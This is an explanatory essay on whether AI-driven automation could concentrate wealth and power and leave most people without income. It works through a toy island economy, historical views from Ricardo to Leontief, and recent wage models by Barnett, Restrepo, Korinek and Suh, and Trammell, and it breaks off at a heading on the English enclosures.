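# Could advanced technology leave most people without means? Wealth concentration, power and the distributional concern

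## What does it mean for the majority to be left without means?

The distributional concern about advanced technology is that machines able to do most work, above all artificial intelligence (AI), will make a small group very rich and powerful while most people lose the income and resources they live on. Economists have argued about versions of this concern since the early nineteenth century, when machinery spread through British industry. AI has revived the argument, mainly because it could take over many kinds of work at once. Earlier machines mostly took over particular tasks, and the people they displaced could look for work elsewhere.

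A person's means are whatever gives them secure command over goods: wages, property, or a dependable claim on other people or the state. Someone on a modest wage has means, even if they live next door to a billionaire. But even a rich country can contain people without means, who have no wage, no property and nobody obliged to help them.

### Three claims

People who worry about the majority being left without means often conflate three claims. The first is that the gap between the richest and everyone else will widen. The second is that most people will be unable to get enough food, shelter and other necessities. The third is that most people will lose their say in important decisions because a small group will be able to make them without effective checks. This third condition is called power concentration.

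All three conditions already exist to some degree. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the fortunes of the three richest men total around $1 trillion, that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and that almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. It also reports that global income inequality is falling, so the three conditions need not rise or fall together.

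An invented island makes the separation clearer. Ten people live there and produce 100 baskets of goods a year. Each person needs 4 baskets to stay alive, so the subsistence wage is 4 baskets. All ten work and earn 6 baskets each. One of them, Ada, also owns the boats, the mill and the land, which bring her the remaining 40 baskets, for a total of 46.

Suppose better boats triple output and double wages. Ada's income more than quadruples, so the gap widens, but everyone has enough and the island council meets as before. Suppose instead that a storm halves every income. Her neighbours now get 3 baskets each and go hungry, although the ratio between their income and Ada's is unchanged and they can still outvote her. Or suppose incomes stay at their original levels, but Ada takes control of the island's only armed boat and shuts the council. Her nine neighbours still have enough to eat, but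 they no longer have a say in how the island is run.

### The basic concepts on the island

Capital means everything productive other than human labour. On the island this is boats and mills, and in a modern economy it is machines, buildings, chips and software. The labour share is the part of total income that is paid for work. The rest is the capital share, which here includes income from land. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. When Ada is rich and her nine neighbours have equal incomes, the Gini coefficient is Ada's share of income minus her share of the population. At the start, this is 0.46 minus 0.10, or 0.36.

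| Island | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Ada's income | Each neighbour's income | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 60% | 46 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Better boats | 300 | 120 | 40% | 192 | 12 | 0.54 |
| Storm | 50 | 30 | 60% | 23 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Full automation, Ada owns everything | 300 | 0 | 0% | 300 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Full automation, equal ownership | 300 | 0 | 0% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

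Full automation means that no work essential to production needs a human. The labour share is zero in both of the automated cases, but in one of them nine of the ten people have nothing, and in the other everybody has five times the old wage. (The first case has a Gini coefficient of 0.90, the maximum for ten people; the maximum approaches 1 as the population grows.) The labour share can therefore collapse while everyone lives comfortably. Whether they do depends on who owns the machines and what the owners owe to everyone else.

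Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all economically valuable work, using robots for physical work. A society could have AGI and still be some way from full automation, because robots take time to build and laws or habits may keep people in their jobs. Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance for all human occupations only by 2116. Several heads of AI companies expect AGI within a few years.

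Before that point, capital and labour are gross complements if more capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. Suppose the islanders double their capital while the same ten people work. Under a standard production formula, if the new boats badly need crews, output reaches 125 baskets, capital's share drops from 40% to 25%, and total wages rise from 60 baskets to 94. If the boats can partly stand in for crews, output reaches 136, capital's share rises to 49%, and wages reach only 70.[^1] Wages go up in both cases, so "gross substitutes" does not by itself mean falling pay. A fuller model is needed to show what would happen to wages once machines could perform every job.

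### Where means come from, and how they could fail

People get their means by selling their work, by owning something that yields an income, or by having a claim on others through family, charity or the state. Most adults in rich countries rely mainly on selling their work for much of their lives. Claims on others vary widely in security. A legal right to a pension is solid, while a gift that the giver can stop at any time barely counts as means.

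One source of income can replace another without anybody suffering. The economist Wassily Leontief gave an example in 1982 (quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). Fifty years earlier, a prosperous Iowa farm family had lived mostly on what were in effect wages for a 75- or 80-hour week. By 1982 machines did much of the work, and the family's implied wages were perhaps lower, but the income from its equipment more than made up the difference. Leontief called the shift practically painless because the same family earned both kinds of income. That was true for families that kept their farms, but most did not stay in farming. Conversable Economist points out that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over the same half-century. Roughly nine in ten of the neighbours left farming and needed other wages, which they could find at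 the time.

The fear that the majority will end up in want is a chain of four links:

1. Work loses its value, so that most people cannot live by selling it.
2. Ownership of capital is narrow, so that most people cannot live on property.
3. The excluded cannot support themselves by producing for one another.
4. No one provides for them, whether family, donors or the state.

All four conditions have to hold for the majority to be left without means. On the fully automated island where Ada owns everything, equal shares in the machines would give each person 30 baskets. If the nine neighbours had their own land and boats, they could still feed themselves. A 12% tax on Ada's income would raise 36 baskets, exactly enough to keep the nine alive. Before automation, the same 36 baskets would have taken more than a third of the island's output. Providing for people therefore takes a smaller share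 of output as output grows. Because the automated island would have no shortage of goods, hunger there would come from the rules about who gets what.

The four links affect one another, though, so multiplying separate odds for each would make the risk look too small. If the people who own the machines also own the land, it becomes harder for others to support themselves, and if the owners can use their wealth to block taxes, provision becomes less likely. The other two claims also don't require all four links. The gap can widen if work loses only some of its value and ownership is narrow, and people can lose their say even when they are well provided for.

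### Two centuries of the argument

The English economist David Ricardo set out an early and careful version of this concern in 1821, in a chapter on machinery added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had previously believed that labour-saving machines benefited every class. In his new example, a capitalist has £20,000 and spends £13,000 of it on wages each year. For one year, half of the workers build a machine. At the end of that year, the capitalist has a machine worth £7,500, but only £7,500 of food and other necessaries instead of the usual £15,000. After he takes his usual profit of £2,000, £5,500 is left to pay wages. He is as well off as before, so he has no reason to regret the machine, but the demand for labour has fallen by more than half. Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery was "conformable to the correct principles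 of political economy".

He did not expect the damage to last. He reasoned that inventions arrive gradually and that cheaper goods let the owners of capital save more, and those savings eventually pay for more workers.

Even so, the chapter dismayed Ricardo's follower J. R. McCulloch. He objected that nobody puts up a machine unless it makes goods cheaper, and that cheaper goods are good for everyone. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) traces how he had built this into a "compensation theory", in which lower prices raise demand, production expands, and the displaced find work again. The theory became a standard answer to fears of automation. Ricardo replied, in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, that machinery helps all buyers as buyers but may reduce the number of people who can buy. In a private letter of 30 June 1821, he took the case to its limit and set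 out the first two links of the chain. If machinery could do all the work that labour does, he wrote, there would be no demand for labour, and only capitalists would be entitled to consume anything.

In 1867, Karl Marx argued that the trouble Ricardo had considered temporary was a law of capitalism. As capital accumulates, he wrote, a growing share goes into machinery and a shrinking share into wages, so demand for labour lags further behind the growth of capital. Displaced workers form an industrial reserve army, whose competition for jobs holds down everyone's pay. When wages rise, employers buy more machines and displace more workers. Marx expected wealth to accumulate at one end of society and misery at the other. He was more careful about wages than his reputation suggests, since he thought workers' lot would worsen whether their pay was high or low.

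Pay and living standards rose. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes estimated that the average standard of life in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold in the modern age, despite enormous population growth. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, reports that the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, while hourly pay and yearly take-home income both rose. This counts heavily against Marx's forecast of misery but much less against Ricardo, who had predicted a recovery. Ricardo also wrote that this recovery depended on the fact that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", a condition that full automation removes.

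Keynes was optimistic about technological unemployment, a term he popularised for the case where people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it a temporary phase, and expected that within a century living standards would be four to eight times higher and a fifteen-hour week would be enough. Incomes in the rich countries have grown on about that scale, but hours have not fallen to match. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, adds that Keynes did not foresee that the well-off would take most of the productivity gains made since the 1980s. Keynes had supposed everyone eight times richer "on the average", but an average does not show how the gains are divided, which is the distributional concern.

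Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, expected the human role in production to shrink as the role of horses had. Tractors, cars and trucks had made horses useless for most work, and cutting their ration of oats could not have saved their jobs. He had already noticed that if the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, the "productivity" of each horse soars. Rising output per worker is thus poor evidence that employers will go on wanting workers. Leontief warned that without new policies on income people would "starve in Paradise", though he also insisted that they have an advantage over horses because they can vote.

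American unemployment was above 10% when Leontief published that warning in September 1982. It then fell and, according to Conversable Economist, was 5.5% or less in several later periods. Median real wages did not collapse either, although the economist who posts as tim h notes in *Learning (more) from horse employment history* that they have not risen much above their 1979 level. Leontief was wrong about mass unemployment, at least on the timescale he had in mind, but his prediction that the gains would not reach everyone equally was more accurate.

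### Who voices the worry now

Some of the people giving the warning expect to get richer themselves. Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, predicted on a podcast that people involved with AI would become 10 to 100 times wealthier, while middle-class pay might double in a decade. Entrepreneur's *Billionaire CEO Says AI Could Make Him 20 Times Richer* reported the remarks in July 2026, including Karp's guess that his own fortune could grow from $15 billion to about $300 billion. Karp called the widening gap the country's biggest problem. His warning is only about the gap, since he also expects the average person's standard of living to rise.

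According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, OpenAI warned in an April 2026 policy paper that AI could concentrate power as well as wealth. Senator Elizabeth Warren has adopted Silicon Valley's phrase "permanent underclass" for displaced workers, which comes closer to the claim that most people could be left without means. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told billionaires in January that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, a mob would design a bad one. Sam Altman of OpenAI long favoured a universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone), but now prefers to give everyone a share of compute, the computing resources that AI runs on.

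Axios interprets such proposals from the very rich partly as an attempt to prevent a revolt against their fortunes, and executives who say AI will remake the economy are also advertising a product. These motives make their forecasts weak evidence of how much work AI will replace. Their concession that the gains may go to a few people is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it invites taxes that many of them would rather avoid.

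80,000 Hours thinks the main danger is that people will lose their say. In its profile of the problem, it treats falling wages chiefly as a step towards a world in which governments get their revenue from AI companies and have less reason to serve their citizens. It ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, but is highly uncertain about its scope and solutions.

[^1]: The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. It is 0.5 when the two are complements and 2 when they are substitutes.

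## What would wages be if machines could do all work?

In a competitive market, a wage tends towards the value of what one more worker adds to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. Suppose a bakery makes 100 loaves a day with four bakers and could make 120 with a fifth. Hiring the fifth is profitable if the wage is less than the value of 20 loaves a day, so rival bakeries will bid the wage up towards that level, but none will pay more. The other four earn the same, because the bakers are interchangeable and the bakery would lose 20 loaves a day whichever of them left.

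Pay therefore depends on what the last worker adds, and a large influx of new workers can lower it for everyone already employed. Better equipment can raise it, since with a second oven the fifth baker might add 30 loaves. Real employers often have some power to pay less than what the last worker adds. Philip Trammell, now head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that this makes no essential difference, provided the wage stays within some fraction of what the worker adds.

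### A hundredfold increase in labour

Matthew Barnett applied this rule to AGI in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He used a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. With illustrative powers, it looks like this:

output = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

Here L is labour, K is capital other than land, W is land and A is the level of technology. The powers add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. Each power is also that input's share of income, which means that workers start with 60%. The wage is the extra output from a little more labour:

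wage = 0.6 × A × L^−0.4 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

The exponent on L is now negative, so adding labour lowers wages if nothing else changes. If AI can do any job as well as a person can, adding AI workers has the same effect on wages as adding people. Suppose AI multiplies effective labour by 100 while capital, land and technology stay the same. Output rises almost 16-fold, but the wage falls to 100^−0.4, or about 16%, of its old level. Human workers' share of income drops from 60% to 0.6%, because they now supply one hundredth of the labour.

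Whether a fall of this size would leave people without basic necessities depends on how much they earn to begin with. A salary of $60,000 would shrink to about $9,500 a year, which would be disastrous for someone with a mortgage but is still far above $3 a day. Someone earning $15 a day would end up below $3. Effective labour would have to grow about 22,000-fold, with everything else fixed, to bring the $60,000 salary down to $3 a day.

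Barnett points out that other things would change too, since AI could help build factories and speed up research. If capital also grew 100-fold, the wage would fall only to 63% of its old level, because the supply of land is fixed. A 58% improvement in technology would then make up the loss. Near-term wages therefore depend on whether capital and technology can keep up with the number of AI workers. Barnett thinks they might not, since the world's stock of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. But he thinks innovation could keep wages up for many years after AGI.

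He is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down as the number of AI workers grew. In an economy of humans, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long because starvation shrinks the workforce. With AI workers, wages could stay below human subsistence, since AI workers need only hardware and power.

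Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are his own judgement, not a result of the formula. They allow for regulations that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers. They concern only wages, and he thinks people may well live comfortably on investments, government support and charity.

### Wages set by the price of compute

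In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages but an equally bleak one about the labour share. (Restrepo sits on the AI company Anthropic's economic advisory council.) In his model, people or compute can do any kind of work, and AGI means that each kind requires a finite amount of compute. For physical work, this requirement includes the energy to run machines. The stock of compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

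Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Producing energy, growing food and moving goods are plausible examples. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it, and its price need not rise without limit. His examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, judging and perhaps academic economics.

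In the long run, compute ends up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only humans delivered goods, while compute did everything else. Factories would produce more every year, but the number of deliveries would barely change. The value of one more delivery would keep rising until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to make it, and somebody would then automate deliveries. The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck, but not to supplementary work, whose value may never rise enough to justify the compute.

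Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's effect, because a data centre and its engineers are worth little without each other. Once compute does some of every kind of bottleneck work, a person doing that work frees up the compute that would otherwise have done it. If replacing an engineer takes 10 units of compute, hiring one is equivalent to installing 10 more units. Output becomes a sum in which each person counts as a fixed quantity of compute.

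Suppose an economy has 1,000 units of compute and ten engineers, each of whom does the work of 10 units. The engineers do 100 of the economy's 1,100 units of work, so they earn 9% of its income. If compute grows to 100,000 units, output rises 91-fold. Each engineer still does the work of 10 units and earns what 10 units earn, so real pay stays the same while the engineers' share of income falls to 0.1%.

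This is why no employer in the model will pay a person more than the cost of the compute that could do the same work. This limit also applies to supplementary work that only humans do, since they keep it only because they do it more cheaply. Such jobs could offer continuity, but their pay would not keep rising with the economy.

Restrepo expresses the limit on the labour share as a formula:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

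Q is total compute and H is the compute needed to replace all human workers. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which puts H between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 for 8 billion people. He puts the world's current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, which would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. With these values, the formula gives a human share of more than 99.99%. The calculation indicates how much hardware full replacement might take, but it does not describe today's economy, in which compute is still far from doing all bottleneck work.

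If compute grew a billionfold, to 10^30, the maximum labour share would fall to between 0.008% and 0.8%. This growth would take about 30 doublings, or 60 years at one doubling every two years. Restrepo also cites a speculative long-run ceiling of 10^54, at which the human share would be indistinguishable from zero.

The brain estimates are a weak point in this calculation, because doing a worker's job may take far less computation than simulating the worker's brain. A computer can add two numbers in one operation, while a brain may use the equivalent of billions. If most jobs take little computation to replicate, the labour share would fall sooner and the cap on wages would be lower. Restrepo argues that total wages would still end up higher than in a world without AGI, but that argument depends on people being able to keep producing as they did before AGI.

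### A gradual or a jagged transition

How wages reach this end point depends on what holds automation back. If AI systems can already do a task but compute is scarce, employers first automate the tasks that need the least compute and reach the more demanding ones later. An accountant, for example, might enter data, prepare tax returns and advise clients. As AI takes over data entry, accountants gradually move to the other two tasks, and their pay dips for a while and then recovers. AI takes over advice only when an accountant's pay has reached the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, so pay does not drop suddenly. Total wages across the economy rise throughout.

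If compute is plentiful and only a working algorithm is missing, employers automate each task as soon as someone discovers how. Pay can then rise or fall suddenly. The largest shock comes when AI becomes able to do a worker's last remaining task. Until then, the accountant earns a premium because nobody else can do work that the economy badly needs. Once AI can give the advice, the accountant's pay drops at once to the cost of the compute. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks AI still cannot do may earn more than ever. Restrepo expects the actual path to mix both patterns.

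The current rental price of one AI chip fits the jagged pattern. In a June 2026 conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute falls steadily when compute is the constraint, and can jump when better algorithms create new uses for it. A single price is weak evidence, though, and a temporary chip shortage would also raise it.

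In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will grow as smoothly as he assumes. They report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that, for many of these tasks, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. AGI could therefore be technically possible long before it is worth using everywhere.

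### Wages that rise and then collapse

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) how wages could collapse before machines can do everything. They model all work as tiny tasks ranked by complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises over time. The tasks are complements, so finishing a product requires some of each.

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over simple tasks and do them in large volume, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the same number of people are left with fewer and fewer tasks that only humans can do. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks require, and some have to compete directly with machines. Because workers in the basic model are interchangeable, everyone's pay then falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

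The turning point depends on how much capital there is. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, capital is ten times as abundant as labour and the tasks are strong complements. Wages rise more than sixfold, peaking when machines can do about 83% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91%, because the remaining 9% of tasks are too few to keep human labour scarce. With equal amounts of capital and labour, wages would bottom out when machines could do only half of the tasks.

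More capital therefore postpones the collapse in wages, and the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They chose their two AGI dates to match the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
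| AGI in 20 years | Everything by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything by year 5 | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. In the burst scenario, the wage collapse is temporary, but someone who had only the first few years of data could not tell it apart from the arrival of AGI.

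Other assumptions change these results substantially. If a fixed input such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and later fall to the return on capital. If AI also automates research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again after a collapse. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking minority who can still do what machines cannot may earn more and more, while most workers earn only the return on a machine. This last case is closest to the concern that most people could be left without means, and average wages could hide it.

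How far wages would collapse is uncertain. Once machines can replace people perfectly, wages depend on how productive human labour is by itself, and Trammell argues that theory does not determine this productivity. He calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of a low wage misguided, and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for taking the mathematical limit as they did.

### Why the models disagree

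Barnett and Restrepo disagree largely because they make different assumptions about returns to scale, meaning how much output grows when the numbers of people and machines both double. In Barnett's long-run argument, output less than doubles because the amount of land stays fixed. Each additional robot leaves slightly less land per worker, and wages fall. Restrepo assumes that output exactly doubles, so each unit of compute stays as valuable as before, and so does the labor of a worker who could replace it.

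According to Trammell, wages fall if machines replace people perfectly and returns to scale are decreasing. With perfect replacement but constant returns, wages can rise or fall. Adding robots is then like adding people and equipment in proportion, which need not change anyone's pay. If people and machines still complement each other even slightly, constant returns imply that wages rise.

He considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for now, because natural resources receive only a small share of income. The earlier example partly supports this, since a hundredfold expansion of both labour and capital cut wages by 37%, which a moderate advance in technology could reverse. But the loss compounds with further expansion, so a millionfold expansion would cut wages to 25% of their old level, and technology would have to improve fourfold to restore them.

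Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. Only some uses of capital help workers. An investor can buy a truck for a human driver or a rack of chips that works alone. If the chips become much more profitable, investors stop buying trucks, and drivers become less productive because they have less equipment. In his example, wages fall towards zero despite constant returns. Wages hold up only if the technology that helps workers also improves, though it can improve somewhat more slowly than the technology that replaces them. Replying to the post, Barnett said that he and Trammell had set out almost the same conditions for falling wages. They still disagree about how likely those conditions are.

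Thompson and colleagues object to Restrepo's assumption of constant returns for a related reason: scarce materials such as rare earth minerals may limit growth even when AI can do all the work. They also doubt his conclusion that workers as a group would gain, because he compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from the move to full automation. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

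In all of these models, the labour share can fall without pay falling. As with the better boats on Ada's island, workers can earn more from a smaller share of a much larger output. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the effect of more AI depends on how easily capital replaces labour (the elasticity of substitution). More AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, workers earn more while their share shrinks.

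Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that twelve industrialised countries are in a similar position today, so a somewhat lower labour share would go with higher average wages. This can't continue all the way to full automation, because in their equations, for any given amount of capital per worker, the wage reaches zero when the labour share does.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

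A common reply is that people will always have something worth doing, even if AI is better at everything. It rests on comparative advantage, a principle economists trace to Ricardo. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) is one of the best-known recent statements of this argument. The principle depends on each producer's opportunity cost, meaning what it gives up to make something.

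Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or 200 meals, while a cook can produce 1 design or 4 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a design for each meal it makes, while the cook gives up only a quarter of one. Total output is therefore higher if the cook makes meals and the AI spends more of its time on designs. If the AI still makes some of the meals, a meal sells for half a design, so the cook earns the equivalent of 2 designs an hour.

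So the cook has a job, but the principle doesn't ensure that 2 designs an hour is enough to live on. Barnett makes this objection, and even a defender of the principle concedes, in a comment on *Why I'm worried about job loss*, that wages could be arbitrarily low if AI and humans are substitutes. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, much as Leontief did, and adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

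The job itself is also less secure than the example suggests, because cooks need kitchens. If a kitchen costs the equivalent of 5 meals an hour to run, a cook who makes 4 an hour is not worth employing even for free. An AI system that makes 200 easily covers the cost. Patel raised a similar problem about future workplaces, where AI systems may think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow. Fitting a human into the process could then cost more than the human contributes. Trammell agreed, adding that a person doing one tenth of a job might lower the speed or quality of the rest.

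Restrepo addresses the version of the reply in which AI and humans divide the work neatly between them. Ricardo's two-country example requires only one country to specialise. A much larger country produces both goods and sets their relative price. In an AGI economy, compute plays the role of the large country. Humans can still gain from trading with it, but the cost of doing their work with compute determines what they earn.

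### Would people pay for a human?

A stronger reply is that in some work, the human is part of what the customer is buying. People still watch chess finals between humans, even though computers play better. Thompson and colleagues argue that no amount of compute could replace athletes, for example, because human struggle is essential to what spectators value.

*What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay by Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, makes a broader case for this point. Imas calls this kind of work the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, people can afford more, and he expects them to spend the extra money on human attention. Something similar happened when workers left American farms, because people can eat only so much and spent their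 rising incomes on other things. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest.

He also has experimental evidence. In a study with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that they believed a human or an AI had made. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but of an AI-made print by only 21%, which suggests that buyers regard AI work as inherently reproducible. The result is far from showing that most people could earn a living from human service, since art is unusually tied to its maker and the experiment measured a premium for exclusivity. Better evidence would be how much more patients will pay for a human doctor to deliver a diagnosis when AI has done everything else. Imas told Patel that economists do not yet have such data.

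Trammell accepts the starting point in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, where he calls such goods "human-intrinsic", but he says robots won't necessarily earn more than people just because they outnumber them. The number of transistors, for example, has grown enormously, yet Patel cites a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has declined, because each transistor became worth less. If people quickly tire of machine-made goods, they could spend most of their money on one another's services, and the labour share could stay high.

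Trammell nevertheless expects the opposite, because machines also produce new things to want. He imagines a Mongolian economist in 1400 trying to predict what people would buy once they were rich. Horses, yogurt and yurts would soon be plentiful, so the economist might conclude that nearly all spending would go to singers. But people invented cars, aeroplanes and thousands of other goods, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Commenting on Imas's essay, Trammell added that the rich have spent relatively more on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet societies hundreds of times richer still spend almost nothing on them.

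This is good evidence against inferring the future from what billionaires buy today, but weaker evidence about teachers and nurses, who are much more numerous than singers. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in care, education, hospitality and similar services. He accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that it will not fall to zero.

Even a tiny share of output could be enough for workers to live on. If output per person rose 100-fold while the labour share fell from 60% to 1%, average pay would be about 1.7 times what it is now. But for most people to benefit, the work would have to be widely spread, and customers would have to keep buying workers' services. Patel pointed out that human workers would spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, while the machine economy would not need to buy their services in return. That money would come back to workers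 only if the owners of the machines chose to spend it on people.

Trammell doubts that the owners will keep paying for human work forever. Some rich people enjoy human company and service and spend freely on them. Others would rather buy more machines, to explore space or just to keep building. The second group saves more, so in the long run it would own most of the wealth, and almost none of its spending would go on wages.

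## Could people outside the machine economy support themselves?

If wages collapsed and the owners of the machines stopped buying anything from everyone else, the people left out could still grow food, build houses and teach children for one another, as they did before the machines arrived. It isn't obvious what would stop them. If nothing did, the machine economy could make its owners immensely rich without making anybody else poorer.

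### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo turns this reply into a proof that total wages cannot fall below their pre-AGI level. His model has only two inputs, human work and compute, and people do all the work before AGI.

Suppose that 1,000 people in this earlier economy each produce 6 baskets a year. AGI arrives, and ten of them, who each earn 5 baskets in the AGI economy, move to a no-AGI zone. There they work exactly as they did before AGI and produce 60 baskets. The AGI economy loses 50 baskets when they leave, because in a competitive market the wage equals what a worker adds. Total output rises by 10 baskets. But in the model, competitive markets already arrange production so that moving workers around cannot raise output. A wage of 5 baskets is therefore impossible, and workers must earn at least 6 on average.

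The option of leaving is enough to hold wages up, even if nobody leaves, because an employer who offered people less than they could make by themselves would have no workers.

The guarantee covers the total wage bill, not each person's pay, so a specialist whose skill AGI makes cheap could still end up much worse off. The ten leavers also have to be a cross-section of the workforce. The proof relies on constant returns to scale, which mean that a small zone produces as much per head as the whole old economy. Ten people could not make antibiotics or tractors, so a real zone would have to be very large or buy such things from the machine economy.

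A more serious problem, which Restrepo acknowledges, is that the proof treats compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for them, and the argument no longer holds. He thinks this competition would do limited damage to wages, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

### When both economies need the same land

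Suppose one person can grow 8 baskets of food a year on a field, and needs 4 of them to stay alive. The farmer can then pay at most 4 baskets a year in rent. If a company can earn the equivalent of 50 baskets a year by covering the same field with solar panels and servers, it will outbid the farmer, who will have nowhere to farm despite being as productive as before.

The production formula used earlier to estimate wages also gives rents. In the case where labour and capital both grow 100-fold on a fixed amount of land, output rises about 63-fold and the wage falls to 63% of its old level. Land keeps its 10% share of income, so the rent on each acre also rises about 63-fold. An acre that cost one day's wages to rent would then cost 100 days' wages.

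Restrepo adds in a footnote that income from work and land together would still rise, even if AGI did nothing to expand the supply of land. The reasoning is the same as before, except that the people who leave for the zone take their share of the land with them. The formula bears this out. Here is an economy that starts with an output of $100,000 per person, with technology unchanged:

| Yearly income per person | Before | After 100-fold growth in labour and capital |
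|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60,000 | $38,000 |
| Rent from an average share of the land | $10,000 | $631,000 |
| Both together | $70,000 | $669,000 |

A worker who owns an average share of the land becomes almost ten times richer, while a worker who owns none loses more than a third of their income. Restrepo writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but many people own no land, whereas everyone has their own labour. People without land would not receive any of the gain through the market, though a land tax could pass some of it on to them.

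Owning a home offers limited protection. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out that most of a typical house's value comes from the building or from being close to other people, and he expects both to matter less in an automated economy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

### Why hunger would not stop the fall

For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, scarce farmland kept most people close to subsistence, and starvation kept wages from staying below it. As Barnett pointed out in an article for Epoch AI, this floor on wages disappears once AI workers can replace people who starve or stop working.

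The lowest wage that could last would then depend on the cost of running an AI worker. Barnett thinks this could be far below the cost of keeping a person alive. Even if its hardware used as much energy as a human body, an AI would produce more because it would never get tired or distracted. In the extreme case, the owners of AI systems would bid up the price of land until growing food became so expensive that a person's wages could no longer buy enough food.

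That point looks a long way off. Trammell puts natural resources' share of world income at around 5%, or higher if urban land is included. The share is much lower than in the distant past and shows few signs of rising. If land's share in the formula is 5% and capital gets the difference, the 100-fold expansion lowers wages by 21% instead of 37%. A 26% improvement in technology is then enough to offset the loss, compared with 58% in the earlier example. Land is also cheap in places. At the prices Trammell cites, the median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Pasture is poorly suited to growing vegetables, but its price suggests that machines are not yet competing for every acre.

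The 5% figure is better evidence about the next few decades than about the end state. Trammell expects land's share to approach 100% eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. The formula can't represent this increase because it holds land's share constant however scarce land becomes. People who already owned enough land to live on would then be in a strong position, unlike those who still had to buy it.

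### The English enclosures

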